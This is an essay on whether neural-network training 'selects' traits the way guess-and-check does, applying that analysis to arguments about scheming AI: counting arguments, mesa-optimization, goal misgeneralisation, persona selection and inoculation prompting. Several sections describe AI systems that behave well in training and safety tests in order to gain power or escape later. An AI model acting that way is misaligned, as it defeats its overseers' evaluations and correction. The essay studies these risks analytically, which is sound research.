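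Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 small networks to tell 0s from 7s, using only 16 images. With the unusually large starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, the trained networks classified 83.6 per cent of new images correctly and the guessed ones 82.8 per cent. Once a network with large weights gets its few training images right, its loss is tiny and almost flat, so gradient descent nearly stops. With more usual starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3 per cent. The guessed networks did no better than before, because shrinking all the weights of a layer by the same factor doesn't change which digit a network of this kind picks.

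Guess-and-check is also extremely slow. If a random network's answers were like coin tosses, it would get 16 images right once in 65,536 tries and 32 images right once in about 4.3 billion. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small trained language model, at 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. The paper's method tends to underestimate such chances, but no plausible correction would make guessing practical. Gradient descent therefore cannot work by guessing, and the volume hypothesis is only that it ends up with much the same networks as guessing would.

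Scherlis and Belrose also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which training draws weights exactly as P<sub>B</sub> does, from a weaker one. They think the strong version is "likely false" for real networks, partly because gradient descent moves faster down steep slopes than shallow ones, so its final weights bunch up in ways that random draws do not. In the weaker version, training ends in a given low-loss region about as often as the region's size would suggest. They found some support for this by training one image-recognition network normally and another with a penalty for doing well on a held-out set of images. The second network generalised worse and sat in a smaller region of similarly behaving weights.

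### When do the two methods agree?

The most recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on how much training data there is. Pakman and colleagues studied small networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. They used a method from physics that moves through the possible weights while avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy it has already met often. This let them reach the rare networks that fit all the data and see how common each level of test accuracy is among them. One search took 645 hours.

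The table gives the results for their basic network on recognising all ten MNIST digits. The second column is the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit the training data.

| Training images | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three of their network designs, both on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures, although for one design the gap on MNIST grew between 300 and 600 images. The overall trend helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and found that random networks did worse than trained ones. Pakman and colleagues report that another group, Yang and colleagues, used much more data and found that most networks with a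 low training loss did as well as trained ones, or better. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images when they found close agreement.

The design of the network matters too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied simplified networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements of it. They proved that, for some kinds of network, guess-and-check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than an untested random network. Gradient descent does well on the same problem. They also proved that, in one simple case, guess-and-check gets better as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect.

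Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result in favour of random networks. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d could have produced the data, and we draw a larger one, of width W and depth D, at random from those that fit n examples. The share of new inputs on which it is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance is then very probably no more than about

w × d × W × D / n,

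leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. The reason is that the larger network can do what the small one does in an enormous number of ways, and these take up much more room than the ways of fitting the examples and failing elsewhere. Madhow and Wang concede that nobody could actually run this method. Their result does not contradict Alexander and colleagues', which concerns other kinds of network, and their limit also gets weaker as W grows.

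So the two distributions can be close, at least for small networks with plenty of data, but they are not the same in general. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) takes a similar middle position, that gradient descent has helpful biases of its own but other biases can explain much of generalisation.

### The reading test again

Guess-and-check works like Sober's classroom, with networks in place of children. The program tests each network on the training data and keeps the first one that passes, without changing any of them.

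Suppose that guess 812 is the first to sort all 16 images into 0s and 7s, and that it also recognises new 7s. It could already do both before the program showed it an image. If the researchers had swapped the two labels, so that every 7 counted as a 0, the program would have rejected guess 812 and perhaps gone on to guess 2,040, but guess 812 would have had the same weights and given the same answers. The training data explain why the program ended with a network that recognises 7s rather than one that calls them 0s, but not why guess 812 recognises 7s, because the random draw of its weights settled that.

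Each guess is also independent of earlier guesses, so this is single-step selection. In Whitelam and colleagues' trial and error, by contrast, one network accumulates small changes.

With gradient descent, the same starting network would have ended up with different weights if the labels had been swapped. This difference between the two methods would remain even if both produced each function equally often. Similarly, the pupils of two schools might read equally well even though one school admits only children who can already read and the other admits anyone and teaches them. We could not work out from the schools' reading scores how any particular child learned to read.

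If the volume hypothesis is right, the same population-level explanation applies to both methods. A function is common among guessed networks and among trained ones because it fits the data and many of the possible settings of the weights produce it. In Lewontin's terms, however, the guessed networks have evolved variationally, since the test has only removed some of them. The trained networks have evolved transformationally, as the Harvard class of 1950 did, because each of them has changed. Mingard and colleagues ask why networks "select for functions that generalise well". The phrase is literally true of guess-and-check, which sorts networks, but metaphorical when applied to a single training run.

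Agreement between the two distributions would not prove that volume explains the results of training, either. For that, researchers would have to show that the larger regions also attract more starting points, as the weaker version of the hypothesis claims.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

The distribution over functions that training could produce matters most when the training data don't determine some important behaviour. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

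The copies started from the same trained model and learned from the same examples. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the random grouping of examples during fine-tuning. The copies that did badly seemed to judge sentences mainly by which words they contained, regardless of order. Later researchers found that the two groups of copies lay in separate basins of the loss, so the seed had determined which basin each copy ended up in.

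The training examples therefore help to explain why every copy scored about 84 per cent on the standard test. Both copies had the same examples, though, so an explanation of why one handled the doctor and the lawyer better than another has to include the seed.

Scores can also differ between seeds largely by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 2.24 percentage points for the larger model and 0.80 for the smaller one. The smaller model's best 15 per cent of runs on one set of examples were only 0.09 per cent better than average on a second set, so choosing among those runs by score would mostly have rewarded luck.

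More recent experiments also show large differences between runs. Pakman and colleagues trained a deeper network on 30 digits by the usual method, which uses a few examples at each step. It averaged 46.2 per cent on new digits, plus or minus 10.1 points.

### A loss with a slight tilt

In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a feature of the training or the seed led to a particular result. A network with one weight, w, makes it possible to work this out exactly. Let the loss be

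L = (w² − 1)² / 4.

The loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hump at 0. Its slope is w³ − w. If we take small steps, a weight that starts above 0 moves to 1 and a weight that starts below 0 moves to −1. If we draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of the runs end at 1.

Subtracting 0.1w from the loss tilts it slightly in favour of positive weights. The slope becomes w³ − w − 0.1, and the point that divides the two valleys moves from 0 to about −0.101. The valleys move to about 1.05 and −0.95. A starting weight drawn from a standard normal distribution is greater than −0.101 about 54 per cent of the time, so about 54 runs in 100 now end near 1.

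The table shows what happens to four starting weights. For the last column, we tilt the loss the other way by adding 0.1w instead of subtracting it.

| Starting weight | No tilt | Tilt towards positive | Tilt towards negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | −1.05 |
| −0.05 | −1 | 1.05 | −1.05 |
| −0.8 | −1 | −0.95 | −1.05 |

The tilt explains why 54 runs in 100, rather than 50, end with a positive weight. But 50 of those 54 started above 0 and would have ended near 1 without it. The tilt changed the outcome only in the other four, which started between −0.101 and 0. So if we pick a network with a positive weight at random and say its weight is positive because training favoured positive weights, we will be right about 7 per cent of the time.

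This figure depends on what we compare the tilt with. If we compare it with a tilt the other way, the dividing point moves to 0.101, and the runs that started between −0.101 and 0.101 would have ended negative. These are eight runs in every 100, or about 15 per cent of those that ended positive. Sober's argument uses this kind of comparison, since it concerns what would have happened if selection had favoured the other trait.

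Guess-and-check instead draws weights from the same bell curve and keeps the first one whose tilted loss is below zero. Only weights between about 0.69 and 1.31 pass, which is about 15 guesses in 100. Every network it keeps has a positive weight, compared with 54 per cent after gradient descent, because the test rejects the whole of the shallower valley, where gradient descent often gets stuck. The tilt therefore explains much more about the population here, but it does not explain why any of the networks that passed has a positive weight, because each had that weight before the test.

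### Does a high probability explain the single case?

Suppose that 95 of every 100 networks trained with some recipe are polite. That percentage is a good reason to expect a particular network trained with the recipe to be polite, but it does not explain what made that network polite. If the recipe was guess-and-check, the test did not make any of the networks polite, however high the percentage.

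In gradient descent, the figure of 54 per cent describes what happens across many seeds. Once we fix the starting weight, training the one-weight network involves no further chance, so a run that starts at 0.8 always ends near 1. Drawing the starting weights from a different distribution would change the percentage, but not the run that starts at 0.8.

A high probability doesn't even show that the feature we are interested in made the difference. With a tilt of 0.4w, the negative valley disappears and every run ends at about 1.16. The probability of a positive weight is then 100 per cent, but half of the runs would have ended positive without the tilt. If the tilt had been equally strong in the other direction, every run would have ended negative. To tell whether the tilt made the difference in a particular run, we need to know how that run would have ended under the alternative, and we can't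 work that out from the percentage.

These probabilities can still help explain individual networks. If nearly every seed leads to the same result, the details of the seed probably don't matter, and we can leave them out of the explanation. With the untilted loss, for example, runs that start at 0.3 and at 2 both end at 1. The first run's weight ended at 1 rather than staying at 0.3 because the loss slopes down towards 1 from both sides. The slope explains that individual run because it acted on that run's weight, and the high probability is evidence that the explanation does not depend on the exact starting point.

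An unlikely result can be explained as well as a likely one. If only one seed in a million leads to a certain function, we can still use the network's starting weights and training steps to explain why it computes that function, even though we wouldn't have expected it before looking at the seed.

It is harder to explain a single network by its architecture. If simple functions occupy a larger share of the possible weight settings in wide networks than in narrow ones, width may explain why wide networks generalise better as a group. But a wider network has more weights, so it is unclear whether we can ask how the same network would have turned out if it had been wider. This difficulty does not arise when we change only the data or the loss.

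Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the regions of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. This would directly estimate P<sub>OPT</sub> for that behaviour, which is the quantity at issue in arguments about how likely training is to produce a scheming AI. For a single network, it would also help to know how close its starting weights were to the edge of the region. A run that starts at −0.05 is so close to the dividing point that a slight tilt changes its result. For a run that starts at 0.8, the tilt would have to be almost four times as strong, and in the opposite direction, to make its weight end up negative.

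## What "training selects for" means in arguments about AI motives

Arguments about whether AI systems will have dangerous motives often depend on what training "selects for". The danger writers discuss most is scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. A claim that training selects for scheming, or any other trait, can mean at least four things. The table illustrates them with a simpler trait, politeness.

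| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Most runs that reach a low loss end with a polite network. | Many runs from different seeds, and runs with another recipe for comparison |
| Strengthening | In this run, the updates made the network more polite because politeness lowered the loss. | Checkpoints showing that a little more politeness lowered the loss when politeness grew, and a rerun from the same start in which it did not help |
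| Leftover | The network became polite for some other reason, and training did not remove the trait. | The source of the trait, and the reason why the updates left it alone |
| Choice | The developers had several networks and kept a polite one. | A record of the candidates and of the tests they took |

The frequency claim is about an ensemble of runs. The choice claim gives a selectional explanation in Sober's sense, as in the example of the company that released the politest of its ten networks. The strengthening claim gives a developmental explanation of one network. The leftover claim explains only why the network still has the trait, much as an answer to Neander's persistence question would explain why thumbs had stayed. How the network got the trait needs a separate explanation.

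A trait can be left over from a network's starting weights, so its survival does not show that it helped. Suppose a small network has a weight, c, that affects the output only when the input is negative, and we train it only on positive inputs. The slope of the loss with respect to c is then zero at every step. If c starts at 0.7, it ends at 0.7, and it affects the output as soon as the network receives a negative input. (Many recipes also shrink every weight a little at each step, and c would then slowly fade.) A trait can even survive when it makes the loss worse. When we tilted the loss towards positive weights, a run that started at −0.8 still ended in the shallower, negative valley.

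The word "selects" can also mislead by suggesting that training chooses among finished minds, some of which want reward and some of which don't. In gradient descent, each update changes the weights that contributed to the rewarded answer. If a network answered politely because it had learned to imitate polite writers, the update strengthens the imitation. It would strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire had helped produce the answer.

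### The analogy with evolution

Some of this language comes from comparing training with evolution. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for this comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer and its standard the base objective. It might produce a network that itself searches for good plans, which they call a mesa-optimizer, with its own mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ.

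Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. To a first approximation, evolution favours organisms that spread their genes. It produced human brains, which can plan, but people rarely care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. In a footnote, they say they don't expect the analogy to stand up to intense scrutiny, but offer it as "evocative" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can occur.

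Evolution favoured organisms by one standard and produced minds that pursue others, so such a mismatch is possible. This is true whether selection explains why Maria likes sweet food or only why people who like it are common. But one mismatch doesn't tell us how often training would produce another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use the analogy in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, they hold that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once such AIs are more powerful than us, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The reply criticizes the book for offering an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute.

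The comparison with evolution has several weak points. Carlsmith (2023) uses it loosely in *Scheming AIs*, but notes that evolution acts on genomes, which build brains, which then learn values. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour. Human culture also has no clear counterpart in training. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that language models begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. A network can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

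Writers also disagree about which part of evolution corresponds to which part of training. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man as having an inner algorithm, which plays the game, and an outer algorithm, which edits the inner one. Evolution was the outer algorithm in the history of the brain, but Byrnes objects to using that history as a guide to how people will build AGI (AI as generally capable as a human). Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares evolution with the learning animals do during their lives, which amounts to many billions of steps in a single generation. He also thinks evolution is a bad analogy for AI training.

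Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues the opposite, that training corresponds to evolution. Evolution slowly compressed a vast amount of experience into DNA, and training slowly compresses a vast amount of text into weights. He thinks learning within a lifetime corresponds to what a network does when people use it after training.

Buckman's match is reasonable for studying how quickly a system absorbs new information. Learning is the better comparison for explaining why one network has the motives it has, because the network exists throughout its training, as Dretske's rat did. This makes a strengthening claim about a network easier to support than a similar claim about Maria and her ancestors. It doesn't make the network's motives any better, since animals learn bad habits too.

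### Counting possible schemers

Carlsmith's argument for taking scheming seriously does not depend on evolution. He considers an AI that pursues goals, understands how its developers are training it and is somewhat more capable than a human. If developers train it by ordinary methods, he thinks there is about a 25 per cent chance that it will do well in training largely to gain power for itself or other AIs.

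Much of his concern comes from comparing possible goals. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power later, almost any long-term goal could motivate an AI to do well, from making paperclips to making everyone happy. The goals that would lead it to do well without scheming are much more specific, such as wanting exactly what the developers reward. Most of the possible AIs that get high reward are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

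Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully trust it. He compares it with guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Similarly, gradient descent may favour non-schemers as a class. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, though he admits it is not very principled. On this argument, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to rule it out.

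*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope for AI Optimists, replies with a parody. A network that has learned its training examples could respond to new ones in almost any way, and only a few of those ways are correct. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that memorises its examples and fails on new ones.

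Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> input-output functions get all of them right. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate. Yet the trained networks learned to add new numbers. Training can also find functions that do badly on new data. In another experiment, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do so, and found many that scored almost perfectly on the training set and no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training from nearby weights reached 98.5 per cent on new data.

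Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. They reject the hazy argument for the same reason, and put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's figure is about 250 times theirs, but it applies only to AIs that already pursue goals and understand their training.

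Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares such arguments with those of creationists, who calculate that hardly any possible proteins work and conclude that evolution could never have found one. These calculations ignore that selection keeps useful partial successes, as the machine did in the faster version of Neander's lottery. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, criticised counting arguments for expecting deceptively aligned AI in a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He worried that people in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments.

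### What to count

The parody refutes a count of functions, but one can count settings of the weights instead. In replies to Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth argued for a corrected count that favours simpler possibilities, because more settings of the weights produce them. If the volume hypothesis is right, most of the weight settings that fit the data produce the few functions that generalise. A count of weight settings can therefore be grounds for expecting networks to generalise, while leaving open whether most of the networks that generalise are schemers.

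It is still hard to decide what to count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are three natural ways to choose it:

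- If we choose both ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a point at random along a radius and draw the chord at right angles through it, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method of drawing a chord of a circle at random treats its own set of possibilities as equally likely, so "at random" has no definite meaning until we specify the method. The same is true of choosing an AI's goals at random.

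A commenter replied that on almost any reasonable way of spreading probability over goals, goals that are friendly to humans get a tiny share. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain and hardly any would produce legs. But animals that intelligent usually have legs, because the process that produced them favoured legs. We don't know how hard it would be to set up training that favours friendly goals to the same degree. The author accepts that counting possible goals can provide some evidence, but gives a count less weight the further it is from how developers train AI.

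With guess-and-check, if 60 per cent of the weight settings that pass belong to schemers, about 60 per cent of the kept networks will be schemers. For gradient descent, that figure is a good guide only if training reaches regions of weights roughly in proportion to their size. Even then, it supports only a claim about how often training produces schemers.

Belrose and Pope's evidence that networks generalise also does not rule out scheming, because a schemer would answer new questions as well as an honest network as long as it expected to gain from doing so. Another reply to their essay argues that the small networks in these experiments could not have schemed at all. Belrose and Pope have shown that counting functions gives bad predictions, but not that schemers are rare among networks capable of scheming. They can still say that if the count was the main reason to expect scheming, little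 reason remains without it.

### Whether training would strengthen scheming

Carlsmith also describes two ways a single network might become a schemer. In the first, it picks up a long-term goal early in training because the goal happens to go along with good performance. Once it understands its situation, it behaves well in order to protect the goal or gain power. The goal would begin as a side effect, but the updates could strengthen it once it contributes to good answers. In the second, the network understands its situation but has a goal that does not earn the highest reward, and the easiest way for gradient descent to improve its performance is to change that goal into one that makes it scheme.

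The second story needs a path of small changes that each improve performance, but some of the parts needed for scheming might be useless without the others. In the two-weight example, b did not grow at all while a was 0, however useful a large b would have been later. Carlsmith recognises this difficulty and is unsure whether gradient descent could gradually turn a non-schemer into a schemer.

Carlsmith also estimates whether scheming would make a network's performance better or worse. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its goal, and then check for chances to escape or take over. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can do fewer than 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but this saves at most about a millionth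 of the network's weights, or 0.0001 per cent. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts performance more than the simpler goal helps. He calls this a toy calculation, and computation and weights are not directly comparable. Both effects may also be too small to affect the result of training.

Another of his examples uses a made-up ratio of 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like, and assumes that each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain possible. A hundred extra steps would then overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may take more than a million. But a test halves the candidates by filtering many networks. Gradient descent changes a single network, and moves it away from scheming only if a slightly weaker tendency to scheme would lower the loss. If scheming doesn't raise the loss, a million steps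 might leave that tendency unchanged.

### One behaviour and several possible motives

Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which the same reward fits two goals. An AI is trained to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an AI that heads for doors and an AI that heads for anything red would earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the first would go to the door and the second to the red objects.

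The training rewarded reaching doors, but either goal takes the AI to a door, so the reward alone cannot explain why it has one goal rather than the other. The explanation must include something else that affected the updates, perhaps that the network could detect red more easily than the shape of a door. Fodor described the same difficulty for frogs. If the small black dots in a frog's pond are usually flies, a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, so he thought natural selection could not make frogs aim at flies in particular.

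Belrose and Pope answer that a frog has no exact inner goal for selection to get right, because goals are human descriptions of patterns in behaviour. They apply the same view to AI, and think that training only needs to produce the right behaviour in all the situations likely to come up. But the red door is a problem for training even on their view, because the two AIs would behave differently in the blue-door maze whether or not we say they have goals, and the training mazes give no reason to expect one result rather than the other.

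Sometimes a small change to the training is enough to separate the possibilities. A reply to their essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which an AI learned to play a video game whose coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go after the coin. An astronomical number of strange strategies would still have fitted those games, but the AI learned the intended one.

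The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, is meant to predict an AI's motives from the behaviour its training favours. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that nearly identical behaviour in training can have very different results after release, depending on the motives behind it. The post defends the model as useful in the short to medium term, but says it omits an important possibility, that an AI might reflect on its motives and change them.

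It is hard to tell an AI's motive from how well it behaves. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training could improve an AI's scores on behavioural tests without changing its underlying motives. Researchers would need tests in which AIs with different motives behave differently, as in the maze with a blue door.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the link between behaviour and motive through personas, the characters a language model can portray. Pre-training, the first stage of training, teaches the model to predict text written by and about many kinds of people and fictional characters. To predict what a character will write next, the model has to represent something like that character's beliefs and aims. Later stages, called post-training, adjust how it portrays one character, the Assistant,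 who answers users' questions. On this account, training the model to give a particular answer to a question makes the Assistant more like a character who would answer that way.

The idea accounts for some surprising results. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states. The old names suggested a character living in the nineteenth century. The idea also fits the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after training a model on insecure code, since someone who slips security holes into code written for others is more likely than most people to be malicious.

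We can put the reasoning into numbers. Suppose that the model initially gives a 95 per cent probability to a helpful Assistant and 5 per cent to a malicious one. Asked for ordinary code, the helpful character would write insecure code one time in 100, and the malicious one 50 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72 per cent.

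Now suppose the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, and either character would have written it 90 times in 100. The answer is the same, but the probability that the Assistant is malicious stays at 5 per cent. The calculation has the same form as the rule for the wolves, with each character's chance of giving the answer replacing the number of offspring.

Researchers have used this difference to prevent bad generalisation, with a method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues credit it to two 2025 papers, by Wichers and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. They describe an experiment in which researchers train a model on the same examples of insecure code as before, but rewrite each request to ask explicitly for insecure code. The model then no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play,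 which teaches acting rather than bullying.

Marks and colleagues do not say how often either model misbehaved, so we cannot tell from their account how complete the protection was. The method may also fail on some models, since Nadaf's similar educational framing did not protect a smaller one. Still, their result is good evidence that rewarding a behaviour does not determine which trait training strengthens.

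"Persona selection" combines two of the claims in the table. The model acquired the characters in pre-training, so they are left over from that stage. Post-training then strengthened one of them, just as rewarding correct answers made Barzdukas and colleagues' model always reply as Alice. Both claims are about one network, and neither covers how often other runs would end with the same character.

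The account leaves some things unexplained. In one of Marks and colleagues' tests, a person says that a coin flip will decide the model's task. If it lands heads, the model will solve a simple problem about dice, and if tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the next word, it chose "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of this test, the model before post-training gave the two about equal probability. The word belonged to the person, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected text that another character was supposed to be writing.

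Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations and do not claim to know which is right. The network might have aims of its own, it might have learned to tell stories in which things go as the Assistant would like, or traits of the Assistant might have leaked into the other characters. In *Persona selection model*, a short statement of the theory, Anthropic asks whether post-training also gives AI systems goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether longer post-training will make them less like characters. The amount of post-training grew during 2025, and Anthropic expects it to keep growing. Marks and colleagues' impression was that the theory had not become less useful that year.

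### One claim about scheming

Suppose a company says, "Our training selects for scheming." We can ask what this implies about a set of training runs and what it implies about the model the company releases.

If the company trained 100 networks from different seeds and 25 of them were schemers, 25 per cent would be the frequency of schemers. Carlsmith's 25 per cent instead measures his confidence, so he could be 25 per cent sure that nearly every run would produce a schemer, or quite sure that a quarter of them would.

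Next, the company repeats the 100 runs from the same seeds with a different reward, and only five of the original 25 schemers are schemers again. No new ones appear. The original reward then explains why there were 25 schemers rather than five, and it made the difference in 20 particular networks. The other five were schemers under both rewards.

The company releases one of the original 100 networks after a safety test. Schemers behave well when they think they are being tested, so all 25 pass, while 15 of the 75 other networks fail because of ordinary mistakes. If the company picks one of the 85 that passed at random, the chance that it is a schemer is 29 per cent, up from 25 per cent without the test. Like the reading test, the safety test does not explain why any particular network that passed is or is not a schemer.

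If the released model turns out to be a schemer, its developers would have to look at its own training to find out why. Showing that training strengthened a trait requires a rerun, which would be expensive for a very large model, but they could study its saved checkpoints. If reasoning about gaining power lowered the loss while that reasoning was growing, the updates may have strengthened it for that reason. If it made no difference to the loss, it may have come from pre-training or been a side effect of other changes.

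The answer would also affect what the developers do next. If the schemer already gives the answers they reward, more training of the same kind will change its motives little or not at all. The developers would need situations in which a schemer and an honest model would answer differently, and in which the model does not realise it is in training.
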